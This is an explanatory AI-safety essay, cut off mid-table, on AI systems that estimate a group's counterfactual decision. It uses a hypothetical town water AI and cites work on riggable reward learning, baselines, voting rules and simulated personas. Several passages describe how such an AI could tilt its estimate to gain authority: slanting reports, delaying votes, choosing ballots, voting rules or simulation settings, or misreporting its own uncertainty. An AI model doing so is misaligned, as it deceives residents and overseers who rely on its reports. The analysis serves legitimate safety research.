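# How an AI can tilt its own estimate of what a group would have decided

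## Why an AI would estimate what a group would have decided

The counterfactual collective will of a group is what the group would have decided, by a stated procedure, had an AI not influenced it. The idea belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from acting against the people they serve. Suppose an AI takes its instructions from a group, such as a town or the users of a service. If the AI is good at persuading people, or controls much of what they read, it can influence the instructions it will receive. Telling it to follow the decision the group would have reached without its influence looks like a way to solve this problem. But the group never made that decision, so someone has to estimate it, and in several versions of the idea the AI itself does so.

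In a hypothetical town, an AI already helps to run the water system. It forecasts demand, schedules the pumps and recommends when to open or close valves, and a human operator approves each change. The council is considering whether to drop the approval step, which would let the AI work the valves and set the pressure on its own. A simple majority of the residents who vote will decide. The town's engineers score the AI on leaks, energy use and complaints, and they built it to raise that score. The extra authority would make this job easier and raise its score, so the AI would benefit from a yes vote even if it had no malice or desire for power.

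Suppose the engineers tell this AI to do what the residents decide. Much of its ordinary work before the vote can affect the result. It writes the monthly report on the network, answers residents who ask how safe the change would be, and picks the week for a noisy repair on the main street. A capable system could sway a close vote through choices like these without making a false statement, and it stands to gain by doing so.

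### Learning processes that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out the mathematics of this kind of situation. A reward function assigns a number to every possible course of events, which fixes what an agent is trying to achieve. The paper considers an agent that acts to maximise this number while it is still learning the function. The human answers it learns from then become something for it to optimise.

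In the running example, a child chooses between two careers by asking one parent, whose answer settles the question. If the answer is "banker", the child gets a reward function that yields 10; if it is "doctor", one that yields only 1, because banking is the easier career to succeed in. Suppose the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the answer.

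The general definition compares policies, a policy being the agent's rule for choosing its actions. Let $h$ stand for a complete history, meaning everything the agent does and observes from start to finish, and let $\xi$ stand for the agent's prior beliefs about what sort of world it is in. The learning process, written $\rho$, attaches to each history an average reward function $e_\rho(h)$. What the agent can expect to learn under a policy $\pi$ is then

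$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h).$$

If this sum changes when $\pi$ changes, the process is riggable, meaning the agent can use its actions to push the expected result in a chosen direction. In the child's case, the sum is the banker's reward function if the policy is "ask the mother" and the doctor's if it is "ask the father".

A process is uninfluenceable when its result depends only on facts that the agent's actions do not change. If the same child asks the same question of parents who are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, even though the child doesn't yet know their answer. Asking either parent reveals an answer that was already settled.

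A middle case shows why the weaker property, unriggability, is not enough. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin flip will decide its colour. Its goal will be to win with that colour. Before the flip, it can press a switch that swaps the goal, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Pressing the switch doesn't change the odds, which remain half for "white should win" and half for "black should win", so the process is unriggable. The agent still presses it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An AI could likewise reverse each town vote it found inconvenient without changing the average outcome of many votes.

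A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every standard it might learn. In one variant of the example, Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1. But this choice is certain to lose a point by either career's own standard, since asking the father would score 10 rather than 9 for banking and 1 rather than 0 for medicine. The paper proves that, for every riggable process, some relabelling of its rewards produces the same kind of loss.

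In a small computer experiment based on the same example, an agent on a grid of twelve squares learned by trial and error. It could walk to either parent, to a pile of money (worth 10 to a banker) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and each step cost 0.1. In one version, both parents would have answered "doctor", and the agent had this information from the start. It learned to ask neither of them. Until it asked, its learning process weighted the two careers equally, which gave walking straight to the money a nominal value of 4.9. Judged by the "doctor" answer it had avoided hearing, the agent earned −0.1. In the town, the equivalent would be an AI that expects a no vote and finds reasons to delay the vote.

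### Asking what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their proposed fix with an example. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written in an hour's time had nobody switched it on, writing the note no longer helps, because the note carries no information about what would otherwise have been there.

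In symbols, let $\mu$ be the environment, that is, the full set of facts about how the world responds to actions. Fix a default policy $\pi$ in advance. Then define the probability of each reward function $R$ as

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

The new rule, $\eta_\pi$, maps facts about the world to reward functions. It uses the reward function that the original learning process $\rho$, which may or may not be riggable, would produce after each possible history. It weights each one by how likely that history would be if the agent followed the default policy in this environment, then adds the results.

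The agent's later actions cannot change this quantity because the only policy on the right-hand side is the default one, which the designers fixed beforehand. In the experiment the default was to walk to the mother, so the correct career was whatever she would say if the agent went to her, and going to the father could not change it. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent with the repaired process went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

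The counterfactual collective will uses the same construction, with a town instead of a parent. The default policy might be for the AI to stay silent on the proposal, though designers could defend other defaults, which might lead to different decisions. The histories are the ways the campaign and the vote might then have gone, and the learning process is the town's majority rule. If the AI must follow the counterfactual collective will, it gains nothing by slanting the monthly report, because swaying the actual vote doesn't change what the town would have decided under the default policy.

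The repair depends on the agent following its instruction properly. Armstrong and colleagues claim that an agent told to follow what was written in an envelope an hour earlier has an uninfluenceable process, adding in brackets that the instruction must be "properly obeyed". Someone can check this by opening the envelope and comparing, but the condition is much more demanding when nobody wrote the note, and the paper does not discuss how anyone would check it then. Its conclusion does concede that designers would have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

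### The target and the estimate

The formula above defines a target. It does not hand the answer to the agent, which never sees $\mu$ directly and has to infer it from what it has observed. The paper has a second formula for that step:

$$P(R \mid h, \eta, \xi) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

The first factor inside the sum is the target, which the agent cannot change. The second is the agent's belief about which world it is in, given what it has seen. In the paper, that belief follows from applying Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to a prior written into the model. The agent therefore has no choice about this belief, and two agents with the same prior and the same history must arrive at the same number.

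An AI asked about an actual town has no such prior. In the water example, it might have a residents' survey from two years ago, turnout figures from past local votes, the minutes of some council meetings and a year of complaint letters. It has to decide which of these to trust, how to model the people who didn't answer the survey, and what to assume about who would have turned out. Different sensible choices give different answers. Suppose they give a yes share anywhere between 46 and 55 per cent. That range is the AI's latitude, meaning the estimates it could report and still defend as reasonable. Because the range extends to both sides of 50 per cent, the AI can defend either a yes or a no.

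An AI may be unable to influence what a group would have decided, yet still produce the estimate of that decision. An estimating AI is one that works out this counterfactual collective will and whose own conduct depends on the result. Because the collective will is counterfactual, the AI can't change the estimate by influencing voters, but it can still tilt the estimate through its calculation.

A reasonable objection is that an AI that really aimed at the counterfactual target would have no motive to fudge its estimate, since a wrong estimate would lead it away from that target. This is correct within the mathematics, where a Bayesian agent with an uninfluenceable process gains nothing by deceiving itself. But it is hard to produce an AI with that aim. The engineers can reward the water AI for preventing leaks, but they can't reward it for matching a vote that never took place, because they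 have no result to compare with its answer. They can see the figure it reports, and that figure unlocks the valves. An AI shaped by what its engineers can see may end up aiming at a favourable report, in which case most of the problem lies in meeting the bracketed condition "properly obeyed".

How much latitude the AI has also depends on who reads its estimate. A council that accepts any professional-looking forecast leaves the AI more room than one with a statistician on its staff, even if both towns are equally hard to predict. When the evidence strongly favours one side, the latitude may not matter. If every defensible method put the yes share between 70 and 80 per cent, the AI could tilt the figure but not change the decision.

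### Proposals to predict what people would decide

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first very powerful AI should work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and act on those wishes wherever they converge. In his simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. For harder questions, the AI runs some complicated procedure on what it knows about Fred's mind to produce an account of his volition. The wiki entry *coherent extrapolated volition* likewise describes the scheme as a prediction that an AI would make and then repeat for humanity as a whole.

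Yudkowsky's extrapolation goes well beyond the counterfactual collective will, which removes the AI's influence and otherwise leaves people as they are. His version also changes what they know and how well they think, and each change adds something to guess at. To limit the danger of guessing, he used the word "spread" for cases in which a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and he wanted the AI to refuse to guess when the combined disorder grew too high. It should then leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut down. He also wanted it to be slower to act on a yes than on a no. Both rules would help the invented town, where a yes hands over authority and a no only keeps the operator. But the AI also calculates the spread. If its latitude extends to how uncertain it reports itself to be, it can tilt that report just as it can tilt the guess, and so get around the rule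 against guessing. Yudkowsky was blunter about human politics, where he said nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred himself protests.

Jan Leike, one of the authors of the 2020 paper and by then at OpenAI, brought the idea down to existing technology. In March 2023 he posted *A proposal for importing society's values* on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and presented it as a concrete step towards Yudkowsky's goal. The model for it is the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, argue about it and reach a decision. A reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, by Leike's (2023) reckoning, and AI systems face millions of questions that turn on values. So he would simulate them:

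1. Collect questions on which an AI's answer depends on values.
2. Pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record everything.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and convictions.
4. For a new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, then combine their views into one answer.

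He imagined a button beside each ChatGPT response that a user could press to contest it. This would convene a simulated mini-public, and if the panel disagreed with the response, the case could go to human reviewers and then into ChatGPT's training. The proposal is quite close to an AI that estimates what a group would decide and acts on the estimate, since a language model's forecast would help govern how a language model behaves. Human reviewers would still come between the forecast and the behavior.

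Leike meant the simulation as a cheap approximation. He wanted people to make the important decisions, and he wanted the simulation checked regularly against real mini-publics, which he regarded as the best measure of success and also the most expensive. He listed as an advantage that anyone could adjust the settings (the rules of debate, the voting method, the make-up of the panel) and see how the answer changed. This helps a sceptical outsider, but it also lets a party that prefers one answer look for settings that produce it. Leike came close to this point when he assessed the proposal against his own list of requirements and concluded that whether the incentives would be right depends heavily on who builds the system.

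Parts of this exist as of 2026. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies "digital twins", language models that stand in for particular citizens. In augmented democracy, which César Hidalgo proposed in 2018, such software agents would let people weigh in on far more questions than they have time for. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of policy proposals drawn from a set of 67, and the dissertation tests how well the twins predict choices that the volunteers had not made. It also predicts, with some success, the preferences of the whole group from a sample of its members, which is a smaller version of the water AI's task. Its security chapter covers outsiders who plant instructions in the text that a deliberation system reads, but an AI with a stake in the answer could tilt its estimate without any outsider's involvement.

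Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, went further and opened a platform to the public. Each user's agent interviews the user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. At intervals it joins open deliberations on its own, writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the proposed statements. A voting rule then picks the winner. Low and colleagues cite Jarrett and colleagues (2025) as the closest earlier work. That paper set a formal standard under which an agent represents a person faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person there. The standard is a counterfactual about a collective decision. As a safeguard, users of the platform can at any time correct anything their agents have written. When Low and colleagues counted, 91 users had submitted opinions through an agent hosted on the platform, and 8 had revised one. Some of the other 83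 may have been happy with what their agents wrote, but the count doesn't distinguish them from users who never looked.

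## Choosing which hypothetical decision to estimate

The instruction to follow what the residents would have decided without the AI's influence fits many hypothetical votes. The residents might vote next week or after six months of meetings, with the AI silent or with no AI in town at all, and on two options or three. Someone has to choose among these before consulting any survey or building any model, and each choice can change the answer.

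### The baseline

The baseline is the imagined course of events, without the AI's influence, that the estimator uses to work out what the group would have decided. The water system has at least three possible baselines.

If nobody had built the AI, operators would run the pumps by hand, and there would be no authority to extend. An estimator could ask how these residents would vote on buying such a system, but that is a different question, because they would have no experience of it. If the AI ran the pumps but stayed silent on the proposal, residents would judge the proposal by their water supply and their bills. If the AI also answered their questions honestly, they might learn that the operator's approval step caught two serious mistakes last year, and some would turn against dropping it. If the step had caught none, honest answers would make residents more likely to support dropping it.

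Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, met the same problem in the case of one person whose preferences change while an AI assists them. To say that the AI influenced the person, they point out, one has to answer "relative to what?" Their answer is an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the AI does nothing. If $\theta_t$ is the person's state of mind at step $t$, a policy $\pi$ influences the person when

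$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

that is, when their mind would probably have taken a different course had the AI done nothing. Carroll and colleagues concede that the inaction policy is hard to pin down in practice, and they advise more caution wherever it is especially hard.

They also see a drawback in serving only the preferences a person would have had under inaction, because this gives up any improvement the AI could bring. People use educational assistants and therapy chatbots to change. This also favours the honest adviser as the town's baseline, since a silent AI withholds true and useful facts about the network. But then someone has to work out what the honest advice would have been and how the residents would have responded. The AI knows the most about both, and it could tilt the estimate by imagining itself giving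 a very persuasive kind of honest advice.

In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child can ask either parent which career to choose. The mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the baseline is a default policy of asking the mother, the target is the banker's reward function, and if it is a default policy of asking the father, the target is the doctor's. Either target is uninfluenceable once the designers have fixed it, but which one they fix depends on the default policy they choose.

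In the grid experiment, which used the mother as the default, the agent with the repaired process went straight to the money in this case and earned 9.9. If the designers had made the father the default, the same walk would have earned −0.1. In another version, all four combinations of answers were equally likely, and the agent with the unrepaired process asked the father because he stood closer. It expected a reward of 5.2, but Armstrong and colleagues calculate its true expected reward as 2.45, because the father contradicts the mother half the time and they count her answer as correct. If the father had been the default, the true expected reward would have been 5.2.

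### When the imagined history begins

The estimator has to choose a date on which the imagined history diverges from the real one. An earlier date removes more of the AI's influence but leaves more to guess. Suppose the water AI has written cheerful monthly reports for two years. If the histories diverge on the day the council published the proposal, the imagined residents have read all those reports, and the estimate counts the trust those reports built as the residents' own. If the histories diverge on the day the AI arrived, that influence disappears, but the estimator has to guess at two years of bills and council elections that never happened.

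Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested several baselines on agents in small grid worlds. Each agent was rewarded for its task and penalized for making its surroundings differ from the baseline. One agent's task was to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. When the baseline was a history in which the agent did nothing from the start, the vase broke in the baseline. Under many of the penalties tested, the agent therefore rescued the vase, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break, so that the world matched the baseline again.

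Starting the baseline just before the agent's latest action fixed this problem but created another. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the next baseline already includes a vase heading for the edge, so the agent isn't penalized when the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by projecting both histories forward and comparing what follows. Slow persuasion in the town raises the same problem. If the baseline restarted each month, the AI could shift opinion in January, and by February the new opinion would count as what the residents thought anyway.

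Instead of estimating a hypothetical decision, a town might use the residents' actual views on some past date. The experiments also tested this kind of baseline, using the starting situation. Under two of the three penalty measures, the agent took a dish of sushi off a belt before a hungry person could eat it, because eating it would have changed the starting situation. An AI bound to a two-year-old survey would likewise have to treat every later change of mind as a disturbance, even if the residents changed their minds on their own.

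"Doing nothing" can be a bad baseline. In an example from the same paper, an agent is driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Similarly, if the water AI did nothing, the taps might run dry and angry residents might vote against it. The sensible baseline is for the AI to keep the pumps running and stay silent about the proposal. Someone still has to decide whether the monthly report on the network counts as part of running the pumps or as campaigning.

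### Supposing a fact away

With the baseline and date fixed, the estimator still has evidence from the real history, much of which the AI has influenced. Armstrong's post *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* illustrates this problem with a murder trial. A journalist blurts out while testifying that the accused, RM, took part in a street brawl. The judge tells the jury to act as if the journalist hadn't said this. A juror could obey in four ways.

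- A causal counterfactual cuts the brawl off from whatever led to it, sets it to "false" and keeps everything the juror has observed. The juror then needs another reason for what the journalist and the judge said. The best one left may be a conspiracy against RM, which would make him innocent.
- An evidential counterfactual also sets the brawl to "false" but cuts no links, so odd explanations spread backwards as well. If RM has a gang tattoo and the whole gang fought, perhaps a mad tattooist marks people in their sleep.
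- The closest-world approach changes the observations too. The juror imagines a world much like this one, with no brawl, no remark about it and no tattoo.
- The closest-model approach suits a juror who knows too much, such as an old friend of RM who watched the brawl. This juror reasons as an ordinary juror would about an ordinary defendant.

Suppose the town tells its AI to imagine that it never sent a February bulletin praising the proposal. The AI's evidence includes forty letters that quote the bulletin. If the AI deletes the bulletin but keeps the letters, it has to find another explanation for the quotations. Perhaps a campaign group was keen enough to forge a bulletin, and a town with such a group might well vote yes. If the AI deletes the letters too, it has to guess what those forty people would have written.

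Armstrong concludes that the right reading depends on why someone wants to suppose the fact away. The town wants to keep the AI from benefiting from its bulletin, which favours dropping the letters. But finding the "closest" world requires a measure of distance between worlds, which Armstrong left for later. His causal version also depends on whether the arrows run from bulletins to trust, because the bulletins made residents trusting, or from trust to bulletins, because trusting residents asked for more of them. A modeller can often defend either diagram, and cutting the arrows gives different results in each.

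### Who decides, on what, and after how much thought

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single aggregate view for an AI to discover. Its designers have to decide whose views count, how to identify them and how to combine them, and different choices can give very different results. In one of his examples, a self-driving car learns its driving habits from its occupants, so other people who breathe its exhaust have no say. Those habits can affect emissions, since a study he cites found that energy use per mile can vary by 13 per cent with the car's programming. He also notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, so excluding children would leave out a large group.

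The water system also serves people who are not on the town's electoral roll. Suppose 1,000 townspeople would vote 520 to 480 to extend the AI's authority, and 100 voters in a village on the same pipe would oppose it by 75 to 25. Including the village would change the result to 555 to 545 against. One could argue for including the villagers because they drink the same water, or for leaving them out because they pay no taxes to the town.

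The residents' circumstances matter as much as their number. They might decide after reading a leaflet, or after ten evenings with the engineers. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food and afterwards asks it to order some. Her instructions conflict, and knowing both in full does not settle which one the assistant should follow. A town might likewise welcome the proposal in a calm spring and reject it after a burst main.

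Someone also has to choose the options on the ballot and their wording. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists ways to abuse these design choices, including counting only one's allies, asking loaded questions and gerrymandering. In a real election, such abuses leave traces, and the people they harm can complain. An AI estimating a vote can get the same effect by changing an assumption in its calculation, and the residents it leaves out may never learn that it made the estimate.

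### The voting rule

Suppose the council asks 100 voters to rank three options: full extension of the AI's authority, a one-year trial, and no extension. Their rankings are as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Full extension | Trial | None |
| 35 | None | Trial | Full extension |
| 25 | Trial | None | Full extension |

Under plurality, each person votes for one option, and the option with the most votes wins. Full extension wins with 40 votes, against 35 for none and 25 for the trial.

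A runoff drops the trial because it has the fewest first choices. Its 25 supporters prefer no extension to full extension, so no extension wins by 60 to 40.

Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time and picks the one that beats each of the others. The trial beats full extension 60 to 40 and no extension 65 to 35, so it wins.

With the same preferences, each option wins under some familiar rule, and the plurality winner would lose a head-to-head vote against either of the others. The result also depends on which options are on the ballot. If the ballot offers only full extension or none, none wins by 60 to 40. If it offers only the trial or none, the trial wins by 65 to 35. An AI that wanted more authority would do best with a plurality vote on all three options. If it couldn't have that, its best choice would be a ballot that left out full extension.

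Even plurality doesn't settle the result, because people sometimes vote tactically. If the 35 opponents expect full extension to win, they can switch to the trial, which they dislike less, and it wins by 60 to 40. If the trial's 25 supporters switch to none instead, none wins by the same margin. According to Baum, research going back to Gibbard and Satterthwaite shows that, under common conditions, no voting rule removes the incentive to vote tactically. The estimator must therefore make assumptions about how tactically the residents would have voted, as well as what they prefer.

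An estimate can also rely on a voting rule that nobody chose. Baum and Slavkovik (a different Baum) observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that methods for aligning AI with human values often combine people's views implicitly or indirectly. If the water AI reads a thousand letters and reports that "residents broadly favour a trial", it has combined them somehow, but a reader cannot tell whether it counted first choices or looked for a compromise.

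### Uncertainty and indeterminacy

Suppose a flood destroys the ballots from a town's real vote before anyone counts them. The vote has a definite result, but the town is uncertain what it is. Interviewing voters would help, and with enough interviews the town could be fairly sure.

The rankings of all 100 voters are known exactly, but the question "what would the town decide?" still has three answers because it doesn't say which rule the town would use. The question is indeterminate, meaning that it isn't specific enough to have just one answer. More interviews would help if the estimator were uncertain about the voters, but here they could only confirm the rankings, so someone has to choose a rule.

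Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about changing preferences. They assume that the designers know a person's possible preferences and how an AI would alter them. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, he would want it never to show him conspiracy material, and afterwards he would want it always to do so. Knowing both sets of preferences doesn't tell the designers which to serve. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from preferences changing, not from uncertainty about them.

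Even a well-specified question may not have a yes-or-no answer. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* describes a disagreement among philosophers of rational choice about cases that never happened. Stalnaker, and Gibbard and Harper, assumed that there is always a fact about which outcome a given choice would have produced, while Lewis and Skyrms assumed only that there is a fact about the chance of each outcome. If rain on polling day could have swung the town's vote, then on Lewis and Skyrms's view the only fact may be a chance, such as 55 per cent, that the town would have voted yes. The town must still decide how its AI should use that probability.

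An estimator can hide indeterminacy by averaging over it, for example by giving the three voting rules equal weight and reporting a one-in-three chance for each option. A council might mistake this for ordinary uncertainty and pay for a bigger survey, which would change nothing. Reporting the winner under each rule would be much more useful, because the council could see that it had a choice to make.

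### What people want and how they err

The town would still face these choices if it tried to infer what its residents really want from how they have behaved, because the same behavior can have different explanations. Suppose residents once voted down water meters and then complained for years about bills that meters would have lowered. They may have valued their privacy more than the savings, or they may have misread the leaflet.

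Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate these explanations. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and blunders. Together they produce the policy $\pi$, which is what the person does in every situation:

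$$p(R)=\pi.$$

An observer sees only the person's policy, $\pi$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is easy to prove, because a planner can produce $\pi$ no matter what the person wants. A resident who always votes no might therefore want the group to decide yes but be very bad at choosing votes that help.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and found that this doesn't help. Among the simplest pairs is one in which the person wants nothing at all and merely behaves as they do. In another, the person wants exactly whatever they happen to do, so they never make a mistake. There is also a mirror image of every explanation. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats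 any reward function as if it were its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

Someone who pursues a goal competently behaves exactly like someone who pursues the opposite goal with perfect incompetence, and the two descriptions of that behavior are about equally long.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that the account a sensible person would give is more complex than the absurd ones. The results also assume that the observer has complete knowledge of the behaviour, so watching for longer wouldn't help. The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People clearly share some of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational, but they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann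 cite work by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

An AI that knew how the residents would act in every situation could still predict how they would vote in the one the town describes, including any mistakes they would make. The problem arises when it must instead estimate what the residents wish for, or how they would vote without their errors. An AI that wanted a "yes" could attribute "no" votes to fear of novelty and treat "yes" votes as considered judgements, and nothing in the voting record would prove it wrong. The honest-adviser baseline has the same weakness if the town tries to separate advice from manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they act badly by the standard of their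 own wishes. The town could apply that test only if it already knew which actions were mistakes.

### What a charter could settle

One reply is that the town could write most of these choices into a charter before the question comes up, so that there is one answer to what the 100 voters would have decided. The charter could name the electorate, the options, the voting rule, the date on which the hypothetical history departs from the actual one, and the number of weeks allowed for discussion. It could specify a baseline in which the AI runs the pumps but says nothing about the proposal. It could count votes as cast, including mistaken ones, so that the AI doesn't have to separate what voters wanted from their errors. Some of these rules would be arbitrary, but the charter is meant to stop the AI from choosing the question, and an arbitrary rule that everyone knows in advance does this about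 as well as a wise one.

A charter's authority cannot come from the charter itself, however, because somebody has to decide who may vote on it. Baum describes this regress as "who gets to vote on who gets to vote". He notes that women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. The town can at least adopt its charter before the AI arrives, so that the AI has no part in writing it.

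The drafters also could not foresee every case. If they expected a choice between full extension and none, someone must later decide whether a trial counts as an option. They could rule that the AI stays silent in the hypothetical vote, but they could not list what the residents would have read and heard in place of its bulletins. If the result would have depended on the weather, no wording can make it definite, though the charter could require the AI to treat anything below, say, a 70 per cent chance of a yes as a no. Someone will have to interpret the charter in the cases it doesn't cover, and if the estimating AI does this, it will again be choosing which vote to estimate.

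## Choosing how to simulate the group

Suppose the town's charter says that residents on the electoral roll will vote by simple majority on whether to extend the AI's authority, after two weeks of discussion in which the AI runs the pumps and stays silent about the proposal. The AI could estimate the result with a simulated group, a set of language-model personas whose answers stand in for those of real people. Researchers often call this a silicon sample, and Leike's simulated mini-publics use the same idea. A simulation costs little and can finish overnight, but running one requires dozens of choices that the charter's drafters probably never thought about.

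### From personas to a percentage

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used a fairly typical procedure to test whether language models can reproduce the opinions of the Korean public. Applied to the water system, it would go like this:

1. Build the personas. The AI writes a profile for each resident, with age, sex, district, education, occupation and perhaps a paragraph about the person's life. It then instructs a language model to answer as that person.
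2. Put the question. Each persona privately picks one of two statements, such as "let the AI work the valves" or "keep the operator's approval".
3. Simulate a discussion. The AI puts the personas into groups of six. In each of three rounds, every persona reads what the group has said so far and adds two to four sentences.
4. Ask the same question again, in private, after each round.
5. Add up the answers and report the share who chose yes.

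Every step has settings, and the table lists only some of them.

| Step | Settings to choose |
|---|---|
| Personas | Which facts to include; whether to present them as a list, an interview or a short biography; real records or invented people |
| Question | Wording and order of the options; whether "undecided" is allowed; one question at a time or the whole questionnaire at once |
| Discussion | Size of the groups; number of rounds; what the personas read beforehand; whether to remind them of their first answer |
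| Adding up | What to do with refusals; how to weight each district; whether to rescale the answers to match known surveys |
| All steps | Which language model to use, and at what temperature |

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. At 0 it almost always picks the most likely word, and at higher values its answers vary more.

The AI could also skip the individual residents and ask a model directly what percentage of the group would give each answer. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compares this method with having the model answer as a single member of a demographic group. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) adds the choice between a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a post-trained one, which developers have trained further to be a helpful assistant. Base models may be the better choice. According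 to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, Binz and colleagues tested both kinds on experiments with about 208,000 participants, and the base models predicted people's answers better in all three model families. The gap has grown with newer models. But a post-trained model is easier to instruct, so an AI could defend using either.

An AI that can choose among five models, four kinds of persona, three temperatures and two question formats, and can include a discussion or leave it out, has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 240 possible specifications. Each one produces an estimate of what the town would have decided.

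### The same people, simulated 252 ways

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how far such choices move the results. The first of two tests used 85 people who had answered two psychological questionnaires. One measures how strongly a person believes that people get what they deserve, and the other compares gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. Cummins ran nine models, each at four temperatures or, for models that reason before answering, at two levels of effort, which made 28 variants. Combining these with three amounts of personal detail and three ways of presenting the questions gave 252 configurations.

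Among the real people, scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26, so people who scored high on one tended slightly to score high on the other. Across the configurations, the same correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so some simulated groups showed the opposite relationship. The most accurate configuration, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 with full personal details, gave 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave −0.18 at 1.5, 0.00 at 0.5 and 0.17 at 0.

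The data from the 85 real people are too noisy to show that the average configuration is inaccurate. When Cummins repeatedly split the group in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, close to a typical configuration's error of 0.26. But this noise can't explain why the configurations disagree so much with one another, because they all simulated the same 85 people. Randomness in the models' answers doesn't seem to explain it either, since the configurations with a temperature of 0 covered the same range.

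Cummins also checked whether each configuration ranked the 85 people correctly and whether its answers were spread out like theirs. No configuration was best on every check, and doing well on one was a poor predictor of doing well on the others. For the questionnaire on just deserts, the configurations that ranked people better tended to be worse at recovering the relationship between the two questionnaires. None ranked people well: the highest correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.40 on that questionnaire and 0.22 on the other.

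For the second test, Cummins returned to a 2023 study in which Argyle and colleagues argued for silicon samples. They gave GPT-3 most of a person's answers to an American election survey and had it fill in a missing one, such as the person's vote or church attendance. They then measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated in the simulated data and in the real data. The two sets of associations had a correlation of .72, which seemed to show that the model had captured how Americans' traits and opinions are related.

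Cummins repeated this with 500 of the respondents and 66 configurations, 53 of which produced enough usable answers. The correlation with the human pattern ranged from .23 to .84, with a median of .58. Some configurations had only a handful of complete respondents, but the range was still .23 to .78 among those with at least 100. A researcher who tried only one configuration could have concluded that the method works well or that it hardly works, depending on the configuration.

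The best configuration in this second test was GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, given all the available information about each person. In the first test, the same model at the same temperature, again with full personal details, did worse than about three quarters of the configurations at recovering the relationship between the questionnaires. Good performance on one task is therefore a weak reason to trust a configuration on another.

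With enough human data on the right question, one can pick a configuration by testing it. Cummins chose the configuration that did best on half of the people and then tried it on the other half. With the 500 election respondents, the chosen configuration still did well, scoring .877 on the first half and .804 on the second. With the 85 people, it missed the human correlation by 0.003 on the first half and by 0.381 on the second. The town has no data on the vote it wants to estimate. It could test configurations on past votes, but it would then be assuming that a configuration that works on one task will also work on another, which these results put in doubt.

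Cummins considers most, if not all, of the choices "in principle defensible". If that is right, an AI could arrive at almost any estimate in the spread by making defensible choices.

### Describing a resident

Jang and colleagues compared 640 Korean personas with two national surveys on eight policy questions. One was whether the country should spend its limited resources first on adapting to climate change, for example with flood defences, or on moving to renewable energy. Another was whether to favour renewable-energy technology or recycling and waste technology. A third was a choice between two kinds of housing support for families, one of them looser income limits on home loans. The table shows the percentage who chose the first option under four descriptions of the person answering.

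| Description | Adaptation first | Renewable technology | Looser loan limits |
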